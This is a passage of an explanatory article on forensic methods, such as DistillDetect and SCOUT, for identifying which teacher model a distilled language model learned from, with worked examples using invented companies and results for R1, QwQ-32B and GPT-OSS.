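R1 resembles o1-preview more than R1's known students resemble R1, and more than OpenAI's own o1 resembles o1-preview. Strong models may resemble each other partly because they solve the same problems correctly by similar steps, so the score may not measure distillation alone. If it did, R1 would look like a remarkably faithful student of OpenAI. Among R1's students, the larger ones scored higher, which could reflect greater ability as well as better imitation.

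Specific phrasing can be a better clue than overall similarity. Under jailbreaks, Qwen-Max often refused to role-play and then identified itself as Claude, in wording very close to Claude's own. Lee and colleagues infer that it had absorbed Claude's safety training. This combination of refusal, name and wording is more distinctive than the name alone, but they don't report how often such wording appears on the web. Developers also choose some stylistic habits deliberately. R1 tends to write "I" in its reasoning, whereas R1-Zero more often used "we" or no first-person pronoun, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to a decision to make the reasoning more engaging for users.

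Two models can also be hard to tell apart before any distillation. In *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, Hasan (2026) used a Qwen model with 3 billion weights as the teacher and one with 0.5 billion as the student. Hasan used a small Llama model as a judge to pick the teacher's answer from a pair of answers to the same prompt. Each pair was presented in both orders, and Hasan kept only the verdicts that agreed. Before distillation, the judge was right 65.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After the student trained on 4,000 of the teacher's answers, the judge's accuracy fell to 58.1%.

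Both models came from the same family, so models from unrelated companies may be easier to tell apart. A better judge also helps. A classifier that Hasan trained for the task was right 77.8% of the time before distillation and 59.8% after. Distillation increased the resemblance in both results, but Hasan could measure the increase only because he had the student as it was before training on the teacher's answers. Someone who sees only the finished student cannot tell how much of the resemblance was already there.

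If Birch-2 says it is Alder's model, that justifies a closer look, with Alder's model as the first candidate to test. If Birch has released the weights, an investigator can run Birch-2 directly, which rules out forwarding and a host's hidden instructions. The investigator can then ask neutral questions in several languages to see whether the name is stable, test a base version, if Birch has released one, to see whether the name was there before fine-tuning, and check whether Birch's declared datasets already contain Alder's answers. If suspicion remains after these checks, controlled statistical tests are worthwhile. They may be worthwhile even if Birch-2 always gives its own name, since ordinary fine-tuning can remove a wrong one.

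## Can token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint reveal the teacher?

Comparing a student model with an earlier version of itself can show how much of its resemblance to another model is new. DistillDetect, a method Rawat and colleagues published in July 2026, measures how much more predictable each candidate teacher's answers are to the student than to this earlier version, called the reference checkpoint.

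### Measuring the change in loss

A language model's next-token probabilities can also be used to score text that it did not write. An investigator supplies a prompt together with another model's answer, and reads off the probability that the scoring model gave to each token in turn. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the answer. It is a tiny number for any answer of normal length, so researchers add the logarithms instead, which gives the log-likelihood. Reversing the sign and dividing by the number of tokens, n, gives the average loss of a model M on an answer y to a prompt x:

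$$\ell_M(x,y) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_M\left(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}\right)$$

A low loss means the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens in the text. A loss of 0.80 corresponds to a typical probability of about 45% per token, and a loss of 1.10 to about 33%.

Fine-tuning a model on a text lowers its loss on that text. Membership inference uses this drop to judge whether a text was in a model's training data. DistillDetect extends the idea from identifying training texts to identifying their author. If a student was trained on one teacher's answers, its loss should also fall on that teacher's answers to new prompts.

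Raw loss is a poor guide to the teacher because some text is easy for every model to predict. Suppose an investigator suspects that the invented Birch-2 learned from Alder's model, and adds a model from a third company, Cedar, for comparison. Cedar's model writes short, conventional solutions. The average losses might be:

| Candidate teacher | Loss of Birch-2 | Loss of the earlier Birch model | Fall in loss |
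|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's model | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.30 |
| Cedar's model | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Birch-2 has the lower loss on Cedar's text, so raw loss points to Cedar. But the earlier Birch model also found Cedar's text easy. The loss on Alder's text fell three times as far between the two versions, which points to Alder. DistillDetect's score is this fall, where S is the student, R the reference checkpoint and T the candidate teacher:

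$$f(T(x),S) = -\left(\ell_S(x,T(x)) - \ell_R(x,T(x))\right)$$

Rawat and colleagues put public prompts to every candidate, so an investigator doesn't need the developer's prompts. They cut each answer at 2,048 tokens so that its length would not reveal the teacher. They averaged each candidate's scores and named the one with the highest average as the teacher. They also tried sorting each candidate's scores from highest to lowest and comparing the candidates rank by rank.

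### From a ranking to a detection

One candidate always scores highest, even if the student had no teacher. To decide whether any distillation happened, Rawat and colleagues look at the margin, the gap between the two highest average scores. In the example, it is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20. A true teacher should score clearly higher than the other candidates, while candidates that taught the student nothing should score about the same as one another.

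The margin must exceed a threshold by more than chance variation between prompts would explain. The researchers set the threshold using models whose history they know, and 0.067 was the most accurate value on their own students. They test the margin against this threshold rather than zero because, with about 200 prompts, even a trivial margin can be statistically distinguishable from zero. They then multiply the p-value by the number of rival candidates, because they picked the leader as the best of several instead of naming it in advance.

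Finally, the result must hold on two separate public sets of prompts, s1 and OpenMathInstruct-2, and point to the same teacher on both. Both sets are mainly maths problems, so agreement between them is a weaker check than agreement between a maths set and a set of ordinary conversations would be.

### Students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues tested the method on students they made themselves. They fine-tuned four small models from Meta, Google and Alibaba separately on roughly 1,000 answers from each of three teachers: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Doing this with both prompt sets gave 24 students, and they kept the 19 that had improved at maths. They added Google's Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students, to the candidate teachers as a decoy. For each student, they used the model before distillation as the reference.

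DistillDetect ranked the true teacher first for all 19 students, using maths prompts they had not trained on. Raw loss identified the teacher for two of Llama's seven students and none of the other 12. Comparing the meaning of the student's and teacher's answers worked for all of Llama's students, but for only one of Qwen's six and none of GPT-OSS's six. DistillDetect also ranked the true teacher first for every student when the prompts asked for code.

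Rawat and colleagues saved one student's weights every 16 training examples and found that 32 examples were enough to identify any of the three teachers. This sensitivity helps an accuser show that a student was trained on a teacher's answers, but it also means that a teacher's first-place ranking is not evidence that it contributed much to the student's abilities.

Unusual instructions can make the teacher harder to identify. Llama 3.3 normally divides its solutions under numbered step headings. When Rawat and colleagues collected the training answers with a prompt that suppressed this habit, DistillDetect identified Llama as the teacher for only two of four students. They identified it for a third student by showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's own answers, so that the candidates would write in a similar style. A developer that asks its teacher for a particular writing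 style may weaken the test without intending to.

The method also worked on seven models that other people had trained. DeepSeek openly distilled six of them from R1, and another group trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on R1's answers. Among ten candidate teachers, including three Claude models and OpenAI's o1 and o3, R1 ranked first for all seven models on both prompt sets. The researchers did not know the original prompts or how the developers had filtered the answers, but they had the exact model each student started from, which is a considerable advantage.

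### Thresholds and unfamiliar teachers

Detection is much less reliable than attribution. Rawat and colleagues tested each student on both prompt sets, once with the true teacher in the pool and once without it. The threshold of 0.067 correctly classified 85.5% of the 76 cases from the 19 controlled students, but only 53.6% of the 28 cases from the seven outside models. Calling every case distillation would have been correct 50% of the time.

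A threshold fitted to similar students did better. The researchers set it using six of R1's seven students and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each student, and got 26 of 28 cases right. The full rule, which includes a significance test and two prompt sets, detected six of the seven students and produced no false positives when they removed R1 from the pool. It missed s1.1-32B because, although R1 ranked first on both prompt sets, its margin on one was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176.

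In that experiment the threshold came from students of the same teacher. For the controlled students, Rawat and colleagues found no false positives when they set the threshold without students built on the same starting model but kept others of the same teacher. When they left out all students of the teacher in question, the full rule named a wrong candidate for five of the 19 students after the researchers had removed the right one. Four of the five were students of GPT-OSS. In a later retest, reported in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted ten such false positives among the 19.

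Rawat and colleagues suggest that the size of the signal depends more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 write out long reasoning, and the full rule detected all twelve of their students. Llama answers more directly, and the rule detected only one of its seven students, although Llama had ranked first for all seven. A threshold low enough for Llama's small margins is too low for the other teachers. They regard this explanation as only suggestive because it rests on three teachers.

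In a real dispute, often nobody will have set a threshold for the suspected teacher. An investigator could set one by training new students on that teacher's outputs. Chen and Du (2026) tried a version of this in *Poster*. They trained 50 copies of a small Llama model on a Qwen model's reasoning and 50 more on reference answers that did not come from Qwen. They then compared the probabilities each suspect gave to Qwen's reasoning with those from the two groups, to see which group it resembled more. The method flagged every distilled suspect and none of the others. With 50 comparison models, the smallest p-value it can return is 1/51, or about 0.02.

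Chen and Du assume that the investigator knows some of the suspect's training prompts and its training procedure, and they acknowledge that training many copies of a frontier-sized model may be too expensive. None of their undistilled models learned from a different teacher's reasoning, so the experiment does not show whether the method can distinguish a student of Qwen from a student of another reasoning model.

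Chen and Du also tested suspect models trained on paraphrased reasoning. These scored lower, especially when a Mistral model did the paraphrasing, but the test still flagged them. Rawat and colleagues left open which model DistillDetect would identify as the teacher when one model writes an answer and another paraphrases it before training.

### Hidden reasoning traces

R1 shows its full reasoning to users. On the two prompt sets, its outputs averaged about 3,600 and 5,100 words, and the final answers made up fewer than 300 of those. Since DistillDetect reads only the first 2,048 tokens, it scored mostly reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues gave DistillDetect only R1's final answers, R1 did not rank first for any of its seven students.

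Guessing among ten candidates would be right about 10% of the time, so a result of zero suggests that the missing reasoning counted against R1. This is probably because these students had learned to begin with a long stretch of reasoning, so they may assign a lower probability to an answer that skips it than the original model did.

Answers without a separate reasoning trace can still help identify the teacher. Llama 3.3 writes no such trace, yet DistillDetect ranked it first for all seven of its students. The researchers scored the same kind of text those students had trained on, which probably matters.

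Matching the text a developer trained on is hard when the provider hides its model's reasoning. OpenAI gives customers only a summary of the reasoning by o1 and o3. Soon after R1's release, Fortune (2025) noted that the step-by-step style of o1's visible responses might be enough to help train a rival. A developer could have trained on those responses, on the summaries, on reasoning it extracted with special prompts, or on reasoning that a model reconstructed afterwards. An outside investigator would have to guess which of these to score. OpenAI could supply the original reasoning, but it would be the right text to score only if the developer had obtained it.

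The method is therefore weakest for the closed reasoning models whose owners have the most reason to use it. Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's summaries and final answers, so they could have directly checked how well the loss comparison works in this situation, but they report only a different test for those students.

### Unusual characters in o1's text

That test relies on o1 and o3 using many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. Rawat and colleagues prepared two versions of each o1 answer. One kept the original characters, and the other replaced each non-ASCII character with a code, so that a round bullet became "\u2022". The meaning is the same, but the coded version should be harder to predict for a model that has learned o1's writing patterns. The gap is the student's loss on the coded version minus its loss on the original, after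 subtracting the reference model's loss from each.

| Model | Reference | Trained on o1? | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small students | Each student before distillation | Yes | 0.057 to 0.073 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Not expected | 0.037 |
| Gemma 3 27B, two versions | Gemma 2 27B, matching versions | Not expected | 0.007 each |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 1.1 7B, instruction-tuned | Not expected | −0.073 |
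| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | Unknown | 0.937 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Unknown | 0.321 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | Unknown | 0.831 |

All four o1 students and the three Gemma 3 models had a statistically significant gap, so anyone who relied on significance alone would have concluded that Google had distilled o1. Rawat and colleagues argue that the size of the gap is the better criterion, since the smallest gap among the o1 students is more than 50% larger than the largest among the Gemma models.

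The Gemma 2 result makes that criterion less secure. Its gap is as large as the strongest o1 student's but in the opposite direction, so ordinary changes between generations of a model can evidently move the measure this far. The comparison is also uneven, because each o1 student had a perfect reference, itself before distillation, while the Gemma models had only older relatives. The researchers used only 100 prompts from one set, and they call the result a cue rather than standalone evidence.

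### QwQ-32B

Rawat and colleagues then applied both tests to models whose teachers, if any, are unknown. They describe the results as preliminary exploration that does not support definite conclusions. They report how the candidates ranked but did not apply the full detection rule to these models.

The case of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B most resembles the successful experiments. Alibaba released a preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the finished QwQ-32B followed in March. With the preview as the reference, R1 ranked first on both prompt sets, well ahead of the next candidate. Neither of the method's main weaknesses applies here, because the reference is a closely related model from just before R1's release and anyone can see R1's reasoning.

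Alibaba's Qwen team, which built the model, says it started from a "cold-start checkpoint" and then applied reinforcement learning with rewards based on outcomes. A cold start usually means fine-tuning on worked examples first, and R1's answers could have entered at that stage, possibly through a public dataset. Similar reinforcement learning could also have made the two models reason alike, since DeepSeek trained R1 in a comparable way. The ranking is good reason to ask Alibaba where its examples came from.

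### DeepSeek-R1

For R1 itself, o1 and the QwQ preview ranked near the top. The character gap was 0.937, almost 13 times the largest gap among the students known to have trained on o1. Rawat and colleagues conclude that R1 may have learned from o1 or the QwQ preview, directly or indirectly.

The test's weak point is that the researchers compared R1 with DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model, rather than with DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was built on. The score therefore includes every change between that model and R1, including all of V3's pre-training. DeepSeek says that pre-training took in OpenAI models' answers from the web. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the data included much mathematics and code, and that the base model had therefore seen a large volume of reasoning. We would expect an o1-like signal if DeepSeek copied o1's answers on purpose, but one could also appear if the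 company's account is true.

A better experiment would use V3-Base as the reference. The subtraction would then cancel out whatever V3-Base learned from the web, leaving the effects of the disputed later training. Even that result would be hard to interpret while o1's full reasoning stays hidden.

The researchers' connections matter because OpenAI is among DeepSeek's accusers. One of the six authors works at OpenAI, and the acknowledgements list gifts from OpenAI, Ai2 and Apple. The researchers have published their code, so others can repeat the comparison with a different reference. They also applied the method to OpenAI's own open-weight models, with awkward results.

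### GPT-OSS

Those results are useful mainly for showing how the ranking can mislead. R1 and the QwQ preview ranked highest for GPT-OSS-120B, and o1 ranked low. Taken literally, this suggests that OpenAI distilled its GPT-OSS models from Chinese ones, but Rawat and colleagues don't draw that conclusion.

The reference model is again a problem. OpenAI has published no suitable earlier model of the same family, so the researchers used GPT-2 XL, from 2019. GPT-OSS will predict almost any modern reasoning far better than GPT-2 does. A candidate can therefore get a high score because GPT-2 gave its text an especially low probability, and the fall in loss then reflects years of general progress as well as the influence of any particular teacher.

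GPT-OSS-20B, the smaller model of the pair, is much closer to GPT-OSS-120B, but if OpenAI trained both on the same teacher's text, the loss on that text is low in both models and the difference largely disappears. In tests by Jang and colleagues on maths prompts, DistillDetect traced all twelve later versions of R1's students to R1 when the reference predated the distillation, but only three when it came afterwards. The choice of reference also changes the character gap for GPT-OSS-120B, which is 0.321 with the smaller model and 0.831 with GPT-2 XL. The very large gap for R1 may also depend a good deal on its reference.

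A reference can also fail if it is the wrong kind of model. In one experiment, Rawat and colleagues tried to identify GPT-OSS as the teacher of a Llama model that had already been trained to follow instructions. They succeeded every time when the reference was an earlier instruction-following Llama, but never when it was a base model without that training.

The other problem is shared ancestry. Suppose that R1 and the QwQ preview picked up some of o1's habits, through the web or otherwise, and that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS on reasoning from o1 or a close relative. GPT-OSS would then assign higher probabilities to R1's text without having trained on it. The real source would rank low because the researchers could not see its reasoning, and R1 would appear to be the source instead. Rawat and colleagues raise this possibility and call any conclusion about GPT-OSS highly uncertain. An o1-like character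 signal in GPT-OSS would not be surprising, since OpenAI made both.

The same confusion could arise between any two candidates with common sources. If Claude ranks first, for example, the student may have trained on Claude's answers or on those of another model trained on Claude's answers. Adding more related models to the pool could reveal the ambiguity, but it would also shrink the margin between the related candidates.

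### Access to the models

Rawat and colleagues say their method needs only black-box access, meaning that the investigator need not look inside the models, but elsewhere they assume access to the probabilities of both the student and the candidate teachers. The score itself needs probabilities only from the student and the reference, and plain text from the candidates. This helps with closed teachers, because their providers generally sell only text.

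The investigator must be able to submit an answer the student did not write and get the probability the student assigns to each token. A chat window does not allow this, so in practice the student's weights have to be public or its developer has to cooperate. Outsiders can therefore test DeepSeek and Alibaba models that anyone can download, but they cannot test Claude as a possible student in the same way.

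*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, October 2025) presents a method that needs the student's weights but only ordinary access to the teacher. For image classifiers, the investigator uses the weights to train a generator of artificial pictures that the student labels with confidence. The investigator then shows these pictures to every candidate teacher and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the student's.

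Given 100 generated pictures, the method picked the right teacher from four candidates in 87–89% of trials on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and from three candidates in 75–79% of trials on the larger ImageNet. A version that gave student and teacher an empty prompt was right every time for ten public text-to-image models. The method became unreliable when matching the teacher made up less than half of the training objective. Shi and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

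Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Leave It to the Experts*, tested language models that use a common design called mixture-of-experts. Such a model contains many sub-networks, the experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Li and colleagues suspected that a student inherits its teacher's pattern of which experts handle which subjects and which work together. For each of nine datasets, they trained a small open model, OLMoE, once with R1's outputs and once without. To avoid needing R1's weights, they trained a stand-in on R1's answers to 280 prompts and compared the students' patterns with the stand-in's.

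Reported accuracy was up to 94% from examining the students directly, and 100% when stand-ins for the students were used as well. In every trial, though, the task was to choose the distilled model from a pair in which exactly one was distilled. An investigator in a real dispute has only the released model, without a matching one that the developer trained without the teacher.

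## Can the teacher be identified from text alone, after further training?

DistillDetect compares a model's token probabilities with those of an earlier version, and outsiders often can't get either set. Suppose Birch offers Birch-2 only through a chat service and keeps the version from before the disputed training private. Birch has probably also trained the model further after that training. It may have used preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, or reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful attempts more likely. Either could make what the model learned from Alder's answers harder to detect. An auditor can still give the same prompts to Birch-2 and each candidate teacher, and compare the texts they write.

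### Grammatical habits

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify teachers this way. Their students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Each student learned a task, such as summarizing news, from one of five teachers: two Llama models, two from Mistral and one Gemma.

The obvious comparisons did not reliably identify the teacher. Measuring how similar a student's text was to each candidate teacher's text worked barely better than guessing. Checking which candidate assigned the highest probability to the student's text, roughly the reverse of DistillDetect, was also unreliable. For instance, Gemma assigned low probabilities to film-review summaries written by its own student.

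Grammar was more useful. Software can label each word with its part of speech, so that "Let me try" becomes verb, pronoun, verb. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell the teachers apart using the 50 most common sequences of four labels in the teachers' texts. On the students' texts, its accuracy ranged from 51% to 71% across seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. Word sequences did slightly worse on six of the seven. The paper's text and table give somewhat different figures for some datasets, so the exact size of the advantage is uncertain.

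The classifier always picks one of the five candidates, even if the real teacher is not among them. Wadhwa and colleagues also warn that further fine-tuning, or training on several teachers, could make the teacher harder to identify.

A student's text may also stay quite different from its teacher's. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that distilled students remained easy to distinguish from their teachers, and in one Mistral pair the separation was almost perfect. An auditor can therefore more usefully test whether the student's text is closer to one candidate teacher's than an unrelated model's would be, instead of expecting a near copy.

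### How SCOUT scores a candidate

SCOUT, which Jang and colleagues published in September 2026, is built around that question. It needs only text from the student and the candidates, and it works in five steps:

1. Put the same prompts, normally 200, to every model. Label the first 2,000 characters of each answer by part of speech, and count every run of three, four or five labels. Punctuation and formatting symbols get labels too.
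2. Average the counts across each candidate's answers to make a profile of that candidate.
3. Discard the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, since they say little about who wrote a text.
4. Measure the distance from each of the student's answers to each profile, and average over the prompts. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 when the patterns occur in the same proportions and 1 when the texts share none.
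5. Standardize each distance by comparing it with how far the other candidates are from the same profile.

The patterns often correspond to habits a reader can see. On maths problems, Llama 3.3 writes headings such as "## Step 1", Qwen3-8B keeps writing "let me", and GPT-OSS drops subjects and articles, as in "Need third". An older Llama model wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers.

The last step matters because some candidates write in a style that is close to everyone's. If all models are near a candidate, the student's being near it means little. For student S and candidate $T_k$, the standardized score is

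$$Z(S,T_k)=\frac{D(S,T_k)-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here D is the average distance from step 4, $\mu_k$ is the other candidates' average distance from $T_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of their distances from $T_k$ across all prompts. A negative score means the student is closer to $T_k$ than the other candidates typically are.

Suppose an auditor compares Birch-2 with models from Alder, Cedar and a third invented company, Elm:

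| Candidate | Birch-2's distance | Other candidates' average distance | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | −2.0 |
| Cedar's model | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.5 |
| Elm's model | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.08 | +0.5 |

Birch-2 is nearest to Cedar's model, but so are most models. Its closeness to Alder's model is more unusual, so Alder's model gets the lowest score and is the leading candidate for the teacher.

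SCOUT names a teacher only if the gap between the two lowest scores, which is 1.5 here, meets a threshold. Otherwise it abstains. With a threshold of 1.0, it would name Alder's model, but it would abstain if Cedar's score were −1.6. The auditor has to set the threshold using other students whose teachers are known.

### Later versions of R1's students

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on twelve models that various groups had built from two students that DeepSeek had openly distilled from R1. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without more text from R1, and the other two had trained on more of it. Each method had to pick the teacher from ten candidates, using two sets of maths prompts and two of ordinary conversation.

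| Method | OpenMathInstruct-2 (maths) | s1 (maths) | OASST1 (conversation) | Dolly (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| DistillDetect, reference from before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| DistillDetect, reference already distilled | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Language model as judge (Mistral) | 12 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Language model as judge (Solar) | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

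*Number of the twelve models traced to R1.*

SCOUT also traced both original students to R1, but it selected other candidates for the two Qwen models from which DeepSeek had made them. This is a useful check, because a method that favoured R1 regardless of the model tested would have selected it for the Qwen models too.

R1's style on maths is so conspicuous that a general-purpose language model could identify it from sample answers. The methods' results differ much more on conversation prompts. DistillDetect did badly on these even with the right reference, so its near-perfect results on maths prompts do not carry over to other kinds of text. SCOUT's distances did little better until the researchers standardized them. The unstandardized distance traced only two of the twelve models on OASST1 and one on Dolly.

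The audit also needs few prompts. With five, SCOUT traced an average of 10.7 of the twelve models on OpenMathInstruct-2 and 11.7 on Dolly.

Still, the twelve successes are not independent, because all the models descend from two students of the same teacher. The methods also had to choose a candidate each time, so this experiment did not test whether SCOUT abstains when it should on a model that has had further training.

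A broader experiment covered thirteen series of public models with five teachers, including Ai2's Olmo 3. For each series, Jang and colleagues measured how much closer the model was to its documented teacher than to the rest of the pool. This gap grew after distillation and stayed above its starting value at all 21 later checkpoints, on both sets of maths prompts. The result is evidence that the traces last, but because the researchers already knew the teachers, it doesn't show that an auditor could have named the teacher in every case.

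They also examined Dream-7B, which fills in and refines a whole passage in stages instead of writing from left to right. Its developers had trained it on answers from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it moved closer to both. SCOUT's verdict can include at most one teacher, so an auditor who relied on it alone would miss at least one of them.

### Students whose teacher is missing from the pool

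To test abstention, Jang and colleagues trained small students, following the design of the DistillDetect experiments. They kept 19 that had learned from maths answers and 19 that had learned from conversation. They audited each student twice, once with its teacher among the four candidates and once without. A result counted only if the method named the same teacher on two prompt sets. A false positive is therefore a student for which the method named the same wrong candidate on both sets when the true teacher was absent.

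| Method | Maths students detected | False positives, maths | Conversation students detected | False positives, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 0 | 15 of 19 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 of 19 | 3 or 10 | 13 of 19 | 5 or 12 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 14 of 19 | 11 | 11 of 19 | 0 |
| Language model as judge (Mistral) | 15 of 19 | 6 | 12 of 19 | 3 |
| Language model as judge (Solar) | 15 of 19 | 4 | 15 of 19 | 5 |

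DistillDetect's lower false-positive count comes from thresholds set partly on students of the same teacher, and its higher count from thresholds set only on students of other teachers. In the first, easier case, this retest produced three false positives among the maths students, where Rawat and colleagues had found none.

SCOUT had no false positives in either case, but it was less accurate on the maths students when the teacher was unfamiliar. Counting each prompt set separately, with and without the teacher, it made 76 decisions about these students. It got 74 right when the threshold came partly from students of the same teacher, and 58 when it did not. On conversation, the change made almost no difference.

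The results show how SCOUT behaves when the real teacher is absent from the pool, which is a common problem in practice. Because every student in these experiments had a teacher, the results do not show how often SCOUT would wrongly identify a teacher when a developer had used none.

The share of patterns discarded in step 3 also needs care. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout, and 10% also worked well. When they discarded 25%, false positives among the maths students rose from zero to 13 of 19, or to all 19 with an unfamiliar teacher. At 50% there were none again. For the later versions of R1's students, SCOUT's score on OASST1 fell from 12 to 1 when the share rose from 15% to 25%. The researchers describe 10–15% as a stable region because it worked across all their experiments. But it may not work for a new teacher and new prompts, so an auditor should first test it on students with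 known histories.

Tests gave little support to other possible explanations for SCOUT's success. Answer length alone could not identify the teachers. When all the teachers used the same sampling settings, which control how random their word choices are, every student was still closest to its own teacher. Removing formatting did not eliminate the signal either, since Llama's students, for example, still wrote "Step 1" without the heading symbols. The researchers did not repeat the harder experiment in which Rawat and colleagues prompted Llama to avoid its usual structure when writing the training answers.

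### Choosing the candidates

The choice of candidates affects SCOUT in two ways: it limits which models can be identified as the teacher, and it sets the standard against which each candidate is compared. If the auditor adds a model that writes much like Alder's, the average distance between Alder's model and the candidates other than Birch-2 falls, so Birch-2's closeness to Alder's model looks less unusual.

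Jang and colleagues tested this with seven public models trained on R1's answers. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT chose R1 for all seven. When they added the other six models to each student's pool, SCOUT chose R1 only once. Every other method that used text alone also identified R1 for only one student, while DistillDetect, which had a reference from before the distillation, still identified it for six. A student's current text can apparently place it near a group of related models without showing which of them taught it. Which one did could decide who is at fault in a dispute, because training on a public model that learned from Claude differs from collecting Claude's answers.

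Standardizing also cannot remove a resemblance unrelated to distillation if it is specific to one student and one candidate. If Birch had built Birch-2 on one of Cedar's open-weight models, the two might share habits from their common pre-training. The other candidates would not share those habits, so comparing with them would make the resemblance look more significant.

Sometimes the right candidate teacher is no longer available. When Jang and colleagues collected conversation answers, they could no longer get Claude 3.5 Sonnet through OpenRouter, so they used Claude Sonnet 4 instead. An outsider investigating a model trained some time ago may have to make a similar substitution, although the teacher's provider may still have the original model or its answers.

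In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text's model family can still be identified when the model version or type of writing changes. Their system, ATLAS, adapts a language model separately to text from each of five families, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and then checks which adaptation makes a new text most probable. It identified the family of 99.7% of texts when the versions and types of writing were familiar. Accuracy fell to 84.3% on newer versions, and to 74.3% when the type of writing was also new, compared with 65.3% for the best competing method. These figures are for text written directly by the models, but Ko and colleagues also report that ATLAS identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tested. An accuser may only need to identify the teacher's family, which is easier than identifying its version.

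An auditor who suspects one particular teacher can test that teacher alone, without choosing a pool of candidates. One such method is the Distillation Lineage Inspector by Zeng and colleagues (2026). Jang and colleagues, who cite it, say it can work from text, but the auditor must first distill other models for comparison and train a detector on them.

Chen and Du's test compares a suspect with 50 distilled and 50 undistilled models. One version, which needs no probabilities, gives the suspect the teacher's reasoning up to each point and counts how often the suspect's preferred next token matches the teacher's. The result was only slightly better than guessing on a single question, but combining results from 500 questions separated the distilled models from the others perfectly. However, the auditor must be able to make the suspect continue someone else's unfinished text, which an ordinary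 chat window does not allow. These tests avoid the problem of choosing candidates but require training comparison models that resemble the suspect.

### When a second teacher replaces the first

The original teacher could mostly still be identified after reinforcement learning and preference optimization, but not after training on another teacher's answers. Jang and colleagues trained 18 of their small students further on 800 answers from a different teacher, with two possible new teachers for each student, making 36 cases. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 16 cases after 40 answers and in all 36 after 200. When students were instead trained on more answers from their original teacher, SCOUT's result never changed.

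To test whether the first teacher was still detectable, the researchers ran a similar experiment with 1,000 new answers per student and removed the second teacher from the pool. By the end, SCOUT ranked the first teacher highest in six of 18 cases, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. Even with a reference checkpoint from before either round of training, DistillDetect named the second teacher in 14 of the 18 cases when that teacher was a candidate.

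These students were small, and their first round of distillation used only about 1,000 answers. A model trained on millions of a teacher's answers might keep the traces longer. The experiment also doesn't show whether the students kept any skills they gained from the first teacher. If they did, a developer could keep benefiting from distillation that text-based tests no longer detect.

There is also a mathematical limit on what any test of current text can recover. Let $P_1$ be the distribution of texts that a model would write after one training history, and $P_2$ the distribution after another. An auditor who considers the two histories equally likely, and sees only the text, can tell them apart with an accuracy of at most

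$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2)}{2}$$

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. At a distance of 0.2, the best possible accuracy is 60%. If the distributions cover the answers to every prompt the auditor uses, no method can beat a coin toss at a distance of 0. Jang and colleagues did not measure this distance for their students, so a better method might still identify the first teacher where SCOUT could not.

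The SCOUT paper concludes that a developer may have used a teacher that SCOUT fails to detect, and that auditors should weigh a positive result alongside independent evidence of the model's history. It leaves open how well SCOUT would work against a developer that tried to hide the source. Even a correct result may be incomplete. If SCOUT identifies Cedar's model as Birch-2's teacher, Birch may still have trained Birch-2 on Alder's answers first.

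## How strong is a statistical match as proof?

The published results for DistillDetect include a p-value of 3.9 × 10⁻¹²¹. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. A tiny p-value is a good reason to reject the null hypothesis, but it is evidence of distillation only if the null hypothesis describes how a student that had never trained on the teacher's outputs would behave.

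### What the tiny p-values rule out

To get this figure, Rawat and colleagues compared four candidates on about 200 prompts and counted how often the true teacher scored highest. Their null hypothesis gave the teacher a one-in-four chance on each prompt. If the teacher wins all 200, the p-value is

$$\left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{200}\approx 3.9\times 10^{-121}$$

For R1's students, which were tested against ten candidates, the smallest p-value was 10⁻²⁰⁰. That is the probability that a given candidate would win 200 prompts in a row if all ten were equally likely to win each one. When one candidate wins every prompt, the p-value depends only on the number of prompts and candidates. Doubling the prompts would square the p-value but tell the investigator little more about the student's training.

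No real model matches the candidates at random, whether or not it was distilled. A student might predict one candidate's style best on every prompt because the student's developer added more human-written text in a similar style. The test would then reject random choice as firmly as it would if the student had been distilled from that candidate.

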